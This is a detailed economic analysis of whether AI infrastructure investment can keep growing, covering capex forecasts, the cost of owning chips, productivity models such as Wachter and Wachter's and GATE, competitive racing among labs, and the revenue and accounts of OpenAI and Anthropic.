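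A buildout on this scale would be larger relative to GDP than any of the American infrastructure booms Van Nieuwerburgh considers, but keeping to it would still require spending growth to slow sharply. If all the hyperscaler capex in Wachter and Wachter's table counted towards the $10.3 trillion, spending after 2027 would need to grow by only about 13 percent a year to reach the total by 2032. If only the American 70 percent counted, the required growth would be about 29 percent. Including other companies' spending would lower both figures. Growth of 44 percent a year would overshoot the projection even in the second case, and annual doubling would overshoot it several times over.

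### What forecasters assumed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines capped the cost of a single training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, citing the cost of past megaprojects. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopted this cap, then $233 billion, and estimated when the most expensive run would reach it. It started from Minerva, a Google model whose final training run cost about $3.27 million, and assumed that costs would keep growing about 3.1× a year. This simple extrapolation reached the cap in 2032, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2031 to 2036.

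In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, investment grows faster once people recognise what AI could do for the economy, but only until it reaches a maximum share of world output.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness projected that worldwide AI investment would roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The last figure would be about 23 percent of US GDP if GDP grew 3 percent a year from 2027. Aschenbrenner estimated that investment on that scale would also require as much electricity as the United States generates and four times the advanced chip output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most such chips. He set no explicit ceiling in the essay, but elsewhere in the series he expected growth to slow near the end of the decade, because the share of GDP going to the largest training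 runs could not keep rising so fast.

Worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion in 2026, nearly twice the $500 billion the essay projected. That is no reason to trust its figure for 2030, because the later years of such a projection are much harder to meet. The rise from $150 billion to $1 trillion took less than 1 percent of world GDP, but reaching $8 trillion would take about another 5 percent.

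Cotra's cap applies to the cost of using computers for a single training run, whereas Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars is the cost of building a cluster. If a $1 trillion cluster lasted four years and a training run occupied it for three months, the run would use up about a sixteenth of its value, or $63 billion. That is under 0.2 percent of US GDP, so a developer could build such a cluster and keep each run well below Cotra's cap of 1 percent, though the total investment would be very large.

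### The slowdown forecast in 2022

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Lohn and Musser, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used the same arithmetic to estimate how long anyone could pay for that growth.

They measured computing power in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, and it cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a training run would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, by May 2023 a single run would cost more than the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP.

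Cheaper computing barely changed the date. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date moved from June to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The formula above is similarly insensitive. When costs double every 3.4 months, doubling the ceiling delays the date by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and that a slowdown "may have already begun" because of cost, a limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

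Training compute had already fallen behind the trend. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, while the trend implied 20,000. According to a forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years.

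Rapid growth then resumed at a lower rate. By March 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) estimated that training compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. Their training costs were doubling roughly every ten months, or growing 2.3× a year. In 2026, the final training runs of all five leading labs together will cost at most about 0.06 percent of US GDP, less than a thousandth of what the old trend implied for one model.

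Lohn and Musser were therefore right that growth of 11.5× a year had to end, but they could infer little from that about what would follow. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications, and less on sheer computing power. Algorithms and hardware did improve, but companies also spent far more on computing. The five hyperscalers' capex was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. *Scaling AI*, a later CSET paper, again reported initial signs that diminishing returns were dampening the drive for larger models, but capex has more than tripled since 2024.

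The same caution applies to the current boom. The arithmetic makes it very unlikely that AI investment will keep doubling every year beyond about 2030, but it could grow more slowly and still outpace the economy for another decade. One flat year would not prove that spending had levelled off either, since the hyperscalers' capex was flat in 2023 and then grew by half in 2024.

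## How much investment the expected returns can justify

AI investment could level off well before it reaches 6 or 10 percent of GDP, because companies will stop adding data centres once they no longer expect the next one to be profitable. When that happens depends on what a data centre costs to own and on how much more productive AI becomes.

### The yearly cost of owning chips

In standard investment theory, a company should keep adding capital until the return it expects from one more unit equals that unit's user cost, which is the cost of owning it for a year. This consists of the return investors require on the money tied up in the unit, plus the value the unit loses over the year (depreciation). Returns normally fall as a company adds capital, because it serves its best-paying customers first.

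Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a return of 15 percent a year after inflation and that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value each year. Its user cost is therefore 40 percent, which means $100 of AI equipment has to earn $40 a year after running costs. For the rest of the economy they assume a 5 percent return and 7 percent depreciation, so $100 of ordinary capital has to earn only $12. Faster depreciation explains 18 points of the 28-point gap, and the higher required return, which compensates investors for risk, explains the other 10. At 40 percent, the $755 billion that the five hyperscalers are forecast to invest in 2026 must earn about $300 billion in its first full year.

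A depreciation rate of 25 percent corresponds to a useful life of four years, which may be too long or too short. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six around 2022. Amazon also moved to six years, then shortened the life of some servers to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits but doesn't increase what an old chip earns. If all AI capital lasted only three years, its user cost would be about 48 percent. Including buildings and power equipment, which last much longer, could lower the average user cost to 30 percent.

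Trained models lose value even faster than chips. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to models. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. But total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned almost as many dollars as before.

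If the market stopped growing, the same loss of share would eliminate nearly all of a model's income, and a lab would have to recover roughly all of the model's cost within a year. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so this is probably too pessimistic for income from large companies with long contracts. Labs also carry much of what they learn into their next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses 40 to 50 percent of its value a year.

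### Working backwards from investment to productivity

Wachter and Wachter start with the investment in AI and calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Most forecasts work in the other direction, from the benefits of AI to the amount of investment they would justify.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces output *Y* from its capital *K* and its productivity *z*, which also covers the labour it uses:

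> *Y* = *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α

In the model, α is one-third, so doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. Productivity in the AI sector normally stays constant, but in a rare "boom" it jumps by a factor of *e*^ξ. Productivity elsewhere does not change.

Applying the user-cost rule to this production function gives the AI sector's best capital stock, where *r* is the required return and δ the depreciation rate:

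> *K* = *z* × (αΩ ÷ (*r* + δ))^(1/(1−α))

The best capital stock for companies is proportional to productivity, so if productivity triples, it triples too. If chips lasted three years, the user cost of capital would rise from 40 to 48 percent, which would cut the best stock by about a quarter.

Ω stands for the chance of a further boom. If *p* is the probability that one arrives next year, then:

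> Ω = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *e*^((1−α)ξ)

Companies have to install capital before they know whether the next boom will come, so the possibility of one makes it worth building more now. Ω equals 1 if there is no chance of a boom, but with a 50 percent chance of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity, it is about 1.47 and the best capital stock is 78 percent larger. A company could therefore be right to build data centres that today's products will never fill. If it can build in stages, it can wait for some of the evidence before committing to the later ones.

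To estimate the size of the boom, Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex just replaced what wore out. At 25 percent depreciation, that implies a starting stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will invest $2,452 billion, on the figures and estimates that Wachter and Wachter use. In the model, this money does three things:

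- $155 billion replaces old capital in the first year.
- About $1,047 billion enlarges the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion.
- About $1,250 billion replaces what wears out of the larger stock over the next three years.

The capital stock ends up 2.7 times as large as it began. The optimal capital stock is proportional to productivity, so companies must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor. The required return doesn't affect this result as long as it is the same before and after the boom.

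Depreciation does affect the factor. At 15 percent, the same formula gives 2.2. The factor also depends on how much of the 2022 spending was really for AI. If only half was, and the other half continued unchanged, the factor would be 4.4 rather than 2.7. But the added output would be the same in dollars, because the larger factor would apply to a smaller sector. The added output is therefore a more reliable result than the factor of 2.7.

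### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, so the scenario probabilities are assumptions rather than estimates.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 |
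|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The moderate scenario is bad for the companies that build data centres, even though they were right about the first boom. AI investment after 2030 is about 60 percent below the estimate for 2027, because the AI sector has finished expanding and only needs to replace old equipment. In this model, investment avoids such a fall only if another boom arrives in time.

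Dividing the last column by the model's own GDP gives investment of about 1.7 percent of GDP in the moderate scenario, 4 percent in the transformative one and 8 percent in the singularity. In each case, replacing worn-out capital takes a little over a fifth of the AI sector's output. At that rate, AI would have to produce nearly half of the economy's output for replacement alone to reach 10 percent of GDP. Investment could exceed these shares only temporarily, while the sector was still growing quickly.

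### Whether companies are right on average

Managers must believe in the 2.7-fold rise for their spending to make sense. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the rise appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data. Telecom companies made a similar bet on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and laid far more than their customers needed. Wachter and Wachter write that if AI companies are making the same mistake, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

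Companies could also be responding rationally to a smaller boom. The estimate assumes that before 2028 no company invests in anticipation of further breakthroughs, which is hard to believe when their leaders constantly predict them. If companies already saw a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size, a rise of about 1.9 would be enough to explain the same investment under the formula for the best capital stock. Some of the current spending would then be a bet on future AI, and companies could cut it quickly if progress disappointed them.

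Share prices provide only weak support. Wachter and Wachter use the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to infer a 4 percent chance of a boom in each year after 2030. Their estimate attributes all of the market's expected growth to AI, and investors may share the managers' optimism. Lenders seem more cautious. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Shareholders could still be right, because a lender gains nothing from a boom beyond repayment with interest.

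### Why one model puts the best investment at $25 trillion

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model of AI and the world economy built at Epoch AI, gives a much larger figure. Under its default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The five hyperscalers invested $381 billion that year, about one sixty-fifth as much.

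In GATE, investment goes into chips and into research on better hardware and software, all of which increase the computing available to AI. More computing lets AI perform more of the tasks that people do, which raises output and leaves more to reinvest. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses investment each year to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. The model includes some delays and bottlenecks, such as the extra cost of expanding quickly and unautomated tasks that limit the gains from automating others.

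The $25 trillion comes mainly from the value of replacing human labour. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that fully automated AI could do much of their work. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months is worth about $25 trillion. In the model, even a slight speed-up in automation therefore justifies enormous spending.

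Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, don't believe its default forecasts. They call its prediction of 23 percent world growth in 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". They tested two reasons for caution. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the model's investment in 2025, and also assuming a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks reduced it only to about 15 percent of world output. They list other possible explanations for the gap, including regulation, taxes and the cost of robots, but say they cannot identify the main one. Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that Erdil, the lead author, also doubts the model's growth forecasts. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating GATE to real-world data as work still to be done.

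One likely explanation is that a benevolent planner would count every gain to consumers as a return when deciding how much to invest, while a company counts only what its customers pay. If several companies sold the same automated labour, competition would lower its price, and much of the $50 trillion would go to customers.

GATE also has only one representative consumer, so it cannot show what happens if the people who lose wages stop buying. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) models two kinds of household that spend different fractions of their income. In one scenario, productivity stalls because demand is too low to justify more AI capacity, even though the technology could still improve.

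GATE could be too cautious in other respects, because it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and the possibility that AI improves its own software explosively without a matching expansion of the economy. Still, its $25 trillion figure is better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much companies can profitably spend.

The best AI investment share need not rise steadily either. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes another economic model, DICE-AI, in which the share falls at first because new ideas get harder to find, and later rises as AI automates more of the economy.

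### The pessimistic case

Investment can also grow faster than its benefits. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, extrapolated AI costs to $2.5 trillion a year in 2030 and an impossible $250 trillion in 2035. The 2030 figure would be about 1.7 percent of world GDP. (The paper says 7 percent, but that is the share of world investment.)

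Martens draws on a test that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2021. When a technology improves quickly, its price falls, and the effect on the whole economy depends on how much more of it people buy. Suppose the price of computing falls by 30 percent. If people buy 20 percent more, total spending on computing falls by 16 percent and the fast-improving sector shrinks as a share of the economy. Sectors that improve more slowly, such as health care and education, then increasingly determine overall growth, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people instead buy twice as much, spending rises by 40 percent and the fast-improving sector raises overall growth, which Nordhaus called "growth euphoria".

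In US data from before generative AI, Nordhaus found that information capital's share was rising, but too slowly for any explosion in growth to be less than a century away. AI spending has since risen much faster. Martens worries that a rising share of investment helps the economy only if output rises too. Otherwise, capital moves from other uses to AI and produces too little in return.

Martens supposes that technology companies make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI. The investment raises productivity by 3 percent in the other nine-tenths, which adds 2.7 percent to GDP. If the technology companies captured half of that gain, they would need an economy of about $72 trillion to recover their investment. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so Martens concludes that $1 trillion is a plausible limit on AI investment.

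This overstates the gain a single investment needs, because it compares the whole cost with one year's gain. At a user cost of 40 percent, $1 trillion of AI capital has to earn $400 billion a year. If AI companies capture half the gains, annual GDP has to be $800 billion higher, or about 1.1 percent of the advanced economies' output.

Spending $1 trillion every year would require much higher earnings. If a quarter of the capital wore out annually, the stock would build up to $4 trillion and have to earn $1.6 trillion a year. GDP in the advanced economies would then have to be about 4.3 percent higher than without AI. That is a large gain, but a one-time rise in the level of output would be enough. Martens, by contrast, thought that sustaining the cost trend to 2030 would take productivity growth of 3 percent a year.

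Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, expects a much smaller gain. His 2024 estimate, which Cunningham sets out, has four steps:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. Automation saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each such task.
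4. Labour is only part of total cost, so productivity across the economy rises by at most 0.71 percent over the decade.

Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because many of the remaining tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend heavily on context and are harder for AI to learn.

If Acemoglu is right, present investment is far too high. A gain of 0.71 percent across the advanced economies is worth about $530 billion a year. Even if AI companies captured all of it, at a 40 percent user cost that income would support only about $1.3 trillion of capital, which would cost about $330 billion a year to replace. The five hyperscalers invested more than that in 2025. They could still profit by taking advertising or software revenue from other companies, which they could do without adding to GDP.

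Most of the disagreement is about the second step. If companies could profitably automate all of the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's method would give about 3 percent. To match the 5 points in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, companies would have to automate roughly a third of all tasks at the same saving per task. Acemoglu used estimates of exposure and profitability from 2023 and 2024, and AI can do far more now. The method also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which account for much of the growth in the most optimistic forecasts.

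Economic data had not settled the question by May 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, because in most sectors fewer than 10 percent of firms used AI, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. Slow adoption is weak evidence about the eventual gain, since electrification took about 40 years. But it matters to investors, because chips bought today will lose most of their value long before a 40-year adoption period ends.

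### Racing for the same profits

Companies may invest more than is worthwhile for them as a group even if each is right about the technology. In a textbook contest, several companies compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With five companies and a prize worth $100 billion, each does best to spend $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. If all five cut their spending in half, each would still have a one-in-five chance, and together they would save $40 billion. No company wants to cut alone, because its chance of winning would fall.

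AI companies have similar incentives. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that a company with too little capacity could lose users to competitors, including Chinese ones. Martens compares the companies to players in a game of chicken and adds that investors have marked down the shares of companies that slow their AI spending.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models the buildout as a contest for a few dominant positions, using company accounts and published deals to calibrate the model. In the model's cautious baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. It rises to about three times the efficient level when demand responds less to lower prices, because extra data centres then mostly take sales from rivals instead of serving new customers.

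Racing on this scale would undermine much of what Wachter and Wachter infer. If only two-thirds of the investment from 2024 to 2027 reflects real productivity, their formula gives a rise of 1.9 instead of 2.7, and the first boom adds about 3 points to GDP instead of 5. If only a third does, the rise is 1.2 and the boom adds less than 1 point, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

Wachter and Wachter recognise this problem and repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity rise ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this doesn't rule out racing, because a company that expected to take over its rivals' customers would want several times its present capital even if AI productivity had not risen at all.

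Labs can also race with the computing power they already have. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their compute to put into research. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule on research shares, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, this would take 69 months. Most of the benefit of slowing down comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, which is 75 percent in the main scenario if the labs go at full speed. Gan also set the strength of commercial competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore illustrates how a race would work but doesn't show that labs are in one.

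### Research that benefits competitors

Research can suffer from the opposite problem, because some of its benefits go to others. Suppose a new training method would cost a lab $1 billion to develop and be worth $3 billion to the world. If competitors copy the method and the lab earns only $800 million from it, the lab won't do the research. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. A data centre has far smaller spillovers, since its owner can charge for every hour of use.

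A new AI model takes revenue from rivals, which encourages too much development, but it also gives customers benefits they don't pay for, which leads to too little. Zhang and colleagues compared these effects for new models on OpenRouter and found that the revenue taken from rivals was worth only about three-quarters as much as the unpaid benefits, so the market produced too little model development. The result depends on simplified assumptions about how customers choose models and how companies set prices, and it doesn't count any danger from more capable AI.

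The companies could therefore be building too many data centres while their labs do too little research. If so, hyperscalers could cut AI infrastructure investment to a more profitable level, and there would be no economic reason for research spending to fall too. In practice the two kinds of spending are hard to separate, because much of the research money comes from investors who hope to win the same race.

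## Whether AI revenue can grow fast enough

Companies can build data centres for a few years on expectations alone, but in the end customers have to pay for them.

### What the spending has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, two-thirds on equipment that lasts five years and one-third on buildings and power supply that last twenty. Investors want a return of 10 percent a year on the money they have not yet recovered.

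| Cost in the first year | | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on equipment | $667 billion ÷ 5 | 133 |
| Wear on buildings and power supply | $333 billion ÷ 20 | 17 |
| Return to investors | 10% of $1 trillion | 100 |
| **Total** | | **250** |

Wachter and Wachter's user cost of 40 percent would give $400 billion for the same trillion, because they assume a higher return and faster depreciation. Electricity and staff are extra, but they cost little compared with the hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so running $1 trillion of them would cost about $24 billion a year.

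The yearly cost of that first trillion falls as the equipment wears out, to $235 billion in the second year and $190 billion in the fifth. But if companies invest $1 trillion every year, the yearly costs add up to $250 billion in the first year, $485 billion in the second, then $705 billion, $910 billion and $1.1 trillion. The revenue they need more than quadruples in four years even though annual investment stays flat. It then climbs slowly towards $1.55 trillion as buildings accumulate.

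| Life of equipment | Required return | First year, $ billion | Fifth year, at $1 trillion every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 250 | 1,100 |
| 3 years | 10% | 340 | 1,030 |
| 6 years | 10% | 230 | 1,010 |
| 5 years | 5% | 200 | 925 |
| 5 years | 15% | 300 | 1,275 |

A shorter equipment life raises the first-year cost by a third but slightly lowers the fifth-year total, because by then companies whose equipment lasts three years have retired two of their five rounds. The three rounds still working would each have to earn about $340 billion, compared with $220 billion each if all five were still running.

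The table below applies the same method to actual spending, using the first set of assumptions. Here, AI investment means the five hyperscalers' combined capex above its 2022 level of $155 billion.

| Revenue needed to cover capital costs, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex stays at its 2027 level | 220 | 440 | 650 | 830 | 980 |
| Capex keeps growing 1.44× a year | 220 | 440 | 770 | 1,230 | 1,900 |

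The figures for 2026 and 2027 are somewhat too high because they are calculated as if companies installed all of each year's purchases in January. They also leave out neoclouds and other smaller builders, which lowers the totals.

### What AI companies earn now

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion, whatever it earned over the previous twelve months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that the total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5× by August 2026.

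| Run rate, $ billion | End of 2025 | Around August 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 65 | 81 (October) |
| OpenAI | 21 | 40 | 50 (November) |
| **Total** | **30** | **105** | **131** |

The latest figures, from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) and *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), show a clear slowdown in growth. At the pace up to August, revenue would have grown more than sixfold in a year. The two companies' combined annualized revenue then rose from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months, a pace of roughly 2.4× a year.

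Growth in actual sales slowed as well. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, and Nolan notes that its quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and its sales for the quarter were running nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

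A few months of data are weak evidence of a trend. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, after rising by only about $6 billion in August and September together. Run rates from unnamed sources can also be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with quarterly sales of $10 billion.

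OpenAI and Anthropic earn a large part of the industry's revenue. The research firm Exponential View estimated that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year (cited in You and Bye). China adds little so far. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Not all of that $200 billion reaches the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. If other sellers of AI spend a similar share, data centre owners receive about $110 billion a year towards capital costs of roughly $220 billion. Investors make up some of the difference. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to buying about $50 billion of compute this year and will probably take in around $35 billion. Advertising covers another part, but Meta and Alphabet report the extra sales from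 recommender systems as ordinary advertising revenue, which is one reason nobody has a good figure for what the hyperscalers earn from AI.

The other reason is double counting between labs and cloud companies. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion, as cloud revenue, to its own $17.0 billion of sales would overstate what customers paid by more than half. Sales through cloud marketplaces can also be counted twice. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic records the full sale as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, adding Amazon's $20 to Anthropic's $100 counts the $20 twice.

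### The wage bill, adoption and prices

Most of the money in the optimistic forecasts comes from AI doing work that people now do for pay. A rough formula for that revenue is:

> revenue = total wages × share of work AI can do × share of that work customers hand over × price of AI as a fraction of the wage

Potlogea and Ho use a figure of about $50 trillion a year for the wages of all workers worldwide. If AI could do the work behind 20 percent of those wages, and customers used it for half of that work at a fifth of what the workers cost, AI companies would take in $1 trillion a year. That would roughly cover the capital costs in 2030 if capex stayed at its 2027 level, but would leave little for anything else. If AI cost a twentieth of what the workers did, revenue from the same work would be only $250 billion.

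Acemoglu's estimate is much harder to reconcile with the spending. He expected companies to automate 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, equivalent to about $2.3 trillion of wages. AI companies would have to collect more than 40 percent of that amount to reach $980 billion in revenue.

The wage bill is only a rough limit on AI revenue, however. AI companies can also sell services that nobody was paid to provide before, such as tutoring for a family that could never afford a tutor. And if AI made the economy much larger, today's wages would be too small a base for estimating that limit. The wage bill is a more useful guide over the next five years than over the next twenty.

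Adoption determines how quickly revenue approaches the bound. You and Bye separate growth that comes from better models from growth that comes from diffusion, meaning more people using what already exists. Diffusion normally follows an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens once most of the likely customers have bought. Revenue can keep growing if each improvement in the models starts a new curve before the last one flattens. Improvements have started a new curve at least twice. ChatGPT raised OpenAI's revenue from tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to 3× in 2024. Coding agents then produced the surge that began around the end of 2025.

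Anthropic's customer figures show that adoption is still uneven. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026). About 250 of them spent more than $10 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Every company may spend as heavily as these customers in a few years, but they may also be software companies with an unusual amount of work that suits AI.

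Price competition could keep AI revenue far below the wages now paid for the work AI can do. Suppose a company pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do with $5 of computing. If only one lab sold such a model, it could charge $80 and the company would still switch. If four labs sold equally good models, they would undercut each other until the price was perhaps $6. The economy gains just as much in both cases, but AI revenue is about 13 times as large in the first.

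So far usage has grown faster than prices have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes total spending on compute as rising even as the cost of each unit falls sharply. But if prices halve every year, customers have to use four times as much AI for revenue to double. Competition has already slowed Anthropic's revenue growth. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and without them revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47.

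Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices because customers pay only for the computing. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, argues that such models narrow the gap on benchmarks but do not replace the integration and support that large companies pay for. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. This is plausible for a bank that has built its systems around Claude, but less so for a programmer who can change models from a menu. The rapid losses of market share that Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter came from buyers like the programmer.

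### Why research can absorb the profits

A lab can make money on every model it releases and still report losses. Suppose each model earns three times its development cost in the following year, after the cost of serving customers. A lab spends $1 billion on its first model. In the second year it earns $3 billion but spends $4 billion on the next model, so it loses $1 billion. In the third year it earns $12 billion, spends $16 billion and loses $4 billion. It keeps losing money as long as its development spending more than triples each year. If spending only doubles in the fourth year, to $32 billion, the lab earns $48 billion and makes a profit of $16 billion.

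Anthropic's accounts look a lot like this. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost only $2.4 billion of that, a margin of about 85 percent. Research and development took another $9.7 billion. (Kahn describes all of this as computing, but it is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill of $8.9 billion, so it probably includes researchers' pay.) Removing research from the accounts gives a very different company:

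| Anthropic, first half of 2026, $ billion | Actual | Without research |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Serving customers | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Research and development | −9.7 | 0 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **Operating result** | **−0.7** | **9.0** |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $81 billion for the half-year, almost none of which came from running its business. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and when its shares rose in value, accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

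The right-hand column shows what a lab's accounts would look like immediately after it stopped research, but the profit would probably not last. If rivals kept improving their models and Anthropic's revenue halved every six months, with its costs falling in proportion, its future operating profits would total about $9 billion, the same as it would have made in the half-year shown. If switching costs were high enough that revenue took two years to halve, the total would be about $48 billion. Anthropic also could not cut all of its research costs at once, because it cannot cancel most of its compute contracts.

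If every lab stopped research at the same time, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the profits could last until open-weight models caught up. This makes it hard to say whether research is an investment or a running cost. If a lab needs a new model every year just to keep its customers, it is like an airline that has to replace its planes, and the profit in the right-hand column is not really available to shareholders.

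Price competition would force AI companies to cut research before it left them unable to cover the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic had halved its prices in the first half of 2026 without selling more, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, still more than three times the cost of serving its customers. But the amount left for everything else would have fallen from $13.9 billion to $5.7 billion, well below what it spent on research alone.

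The margin can change quickly. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third, according to figures from Tully and Sacra. The third-quarter drop was due mainly to the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so it may reverse as cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

### Whether the growth will continue

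The best argument for continued growth is that the industry is still small. Its $200 billion of revenue equals about 0.4 percent of the world's wages, and it has grown quickly with models much less capable than the present ones. Revenue growth sped up in 2025 and the first half of 2026, when it should have slowed as the labs got larger. Demand also seems to have exceeded supply for much of the year. Anthropic paid a premium for half of its third-quarter compute, presumably because it needed the capacity. You and Bye add that diffusion alone would keep revenue rising for a while if models stopped improving. They think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze at that point.

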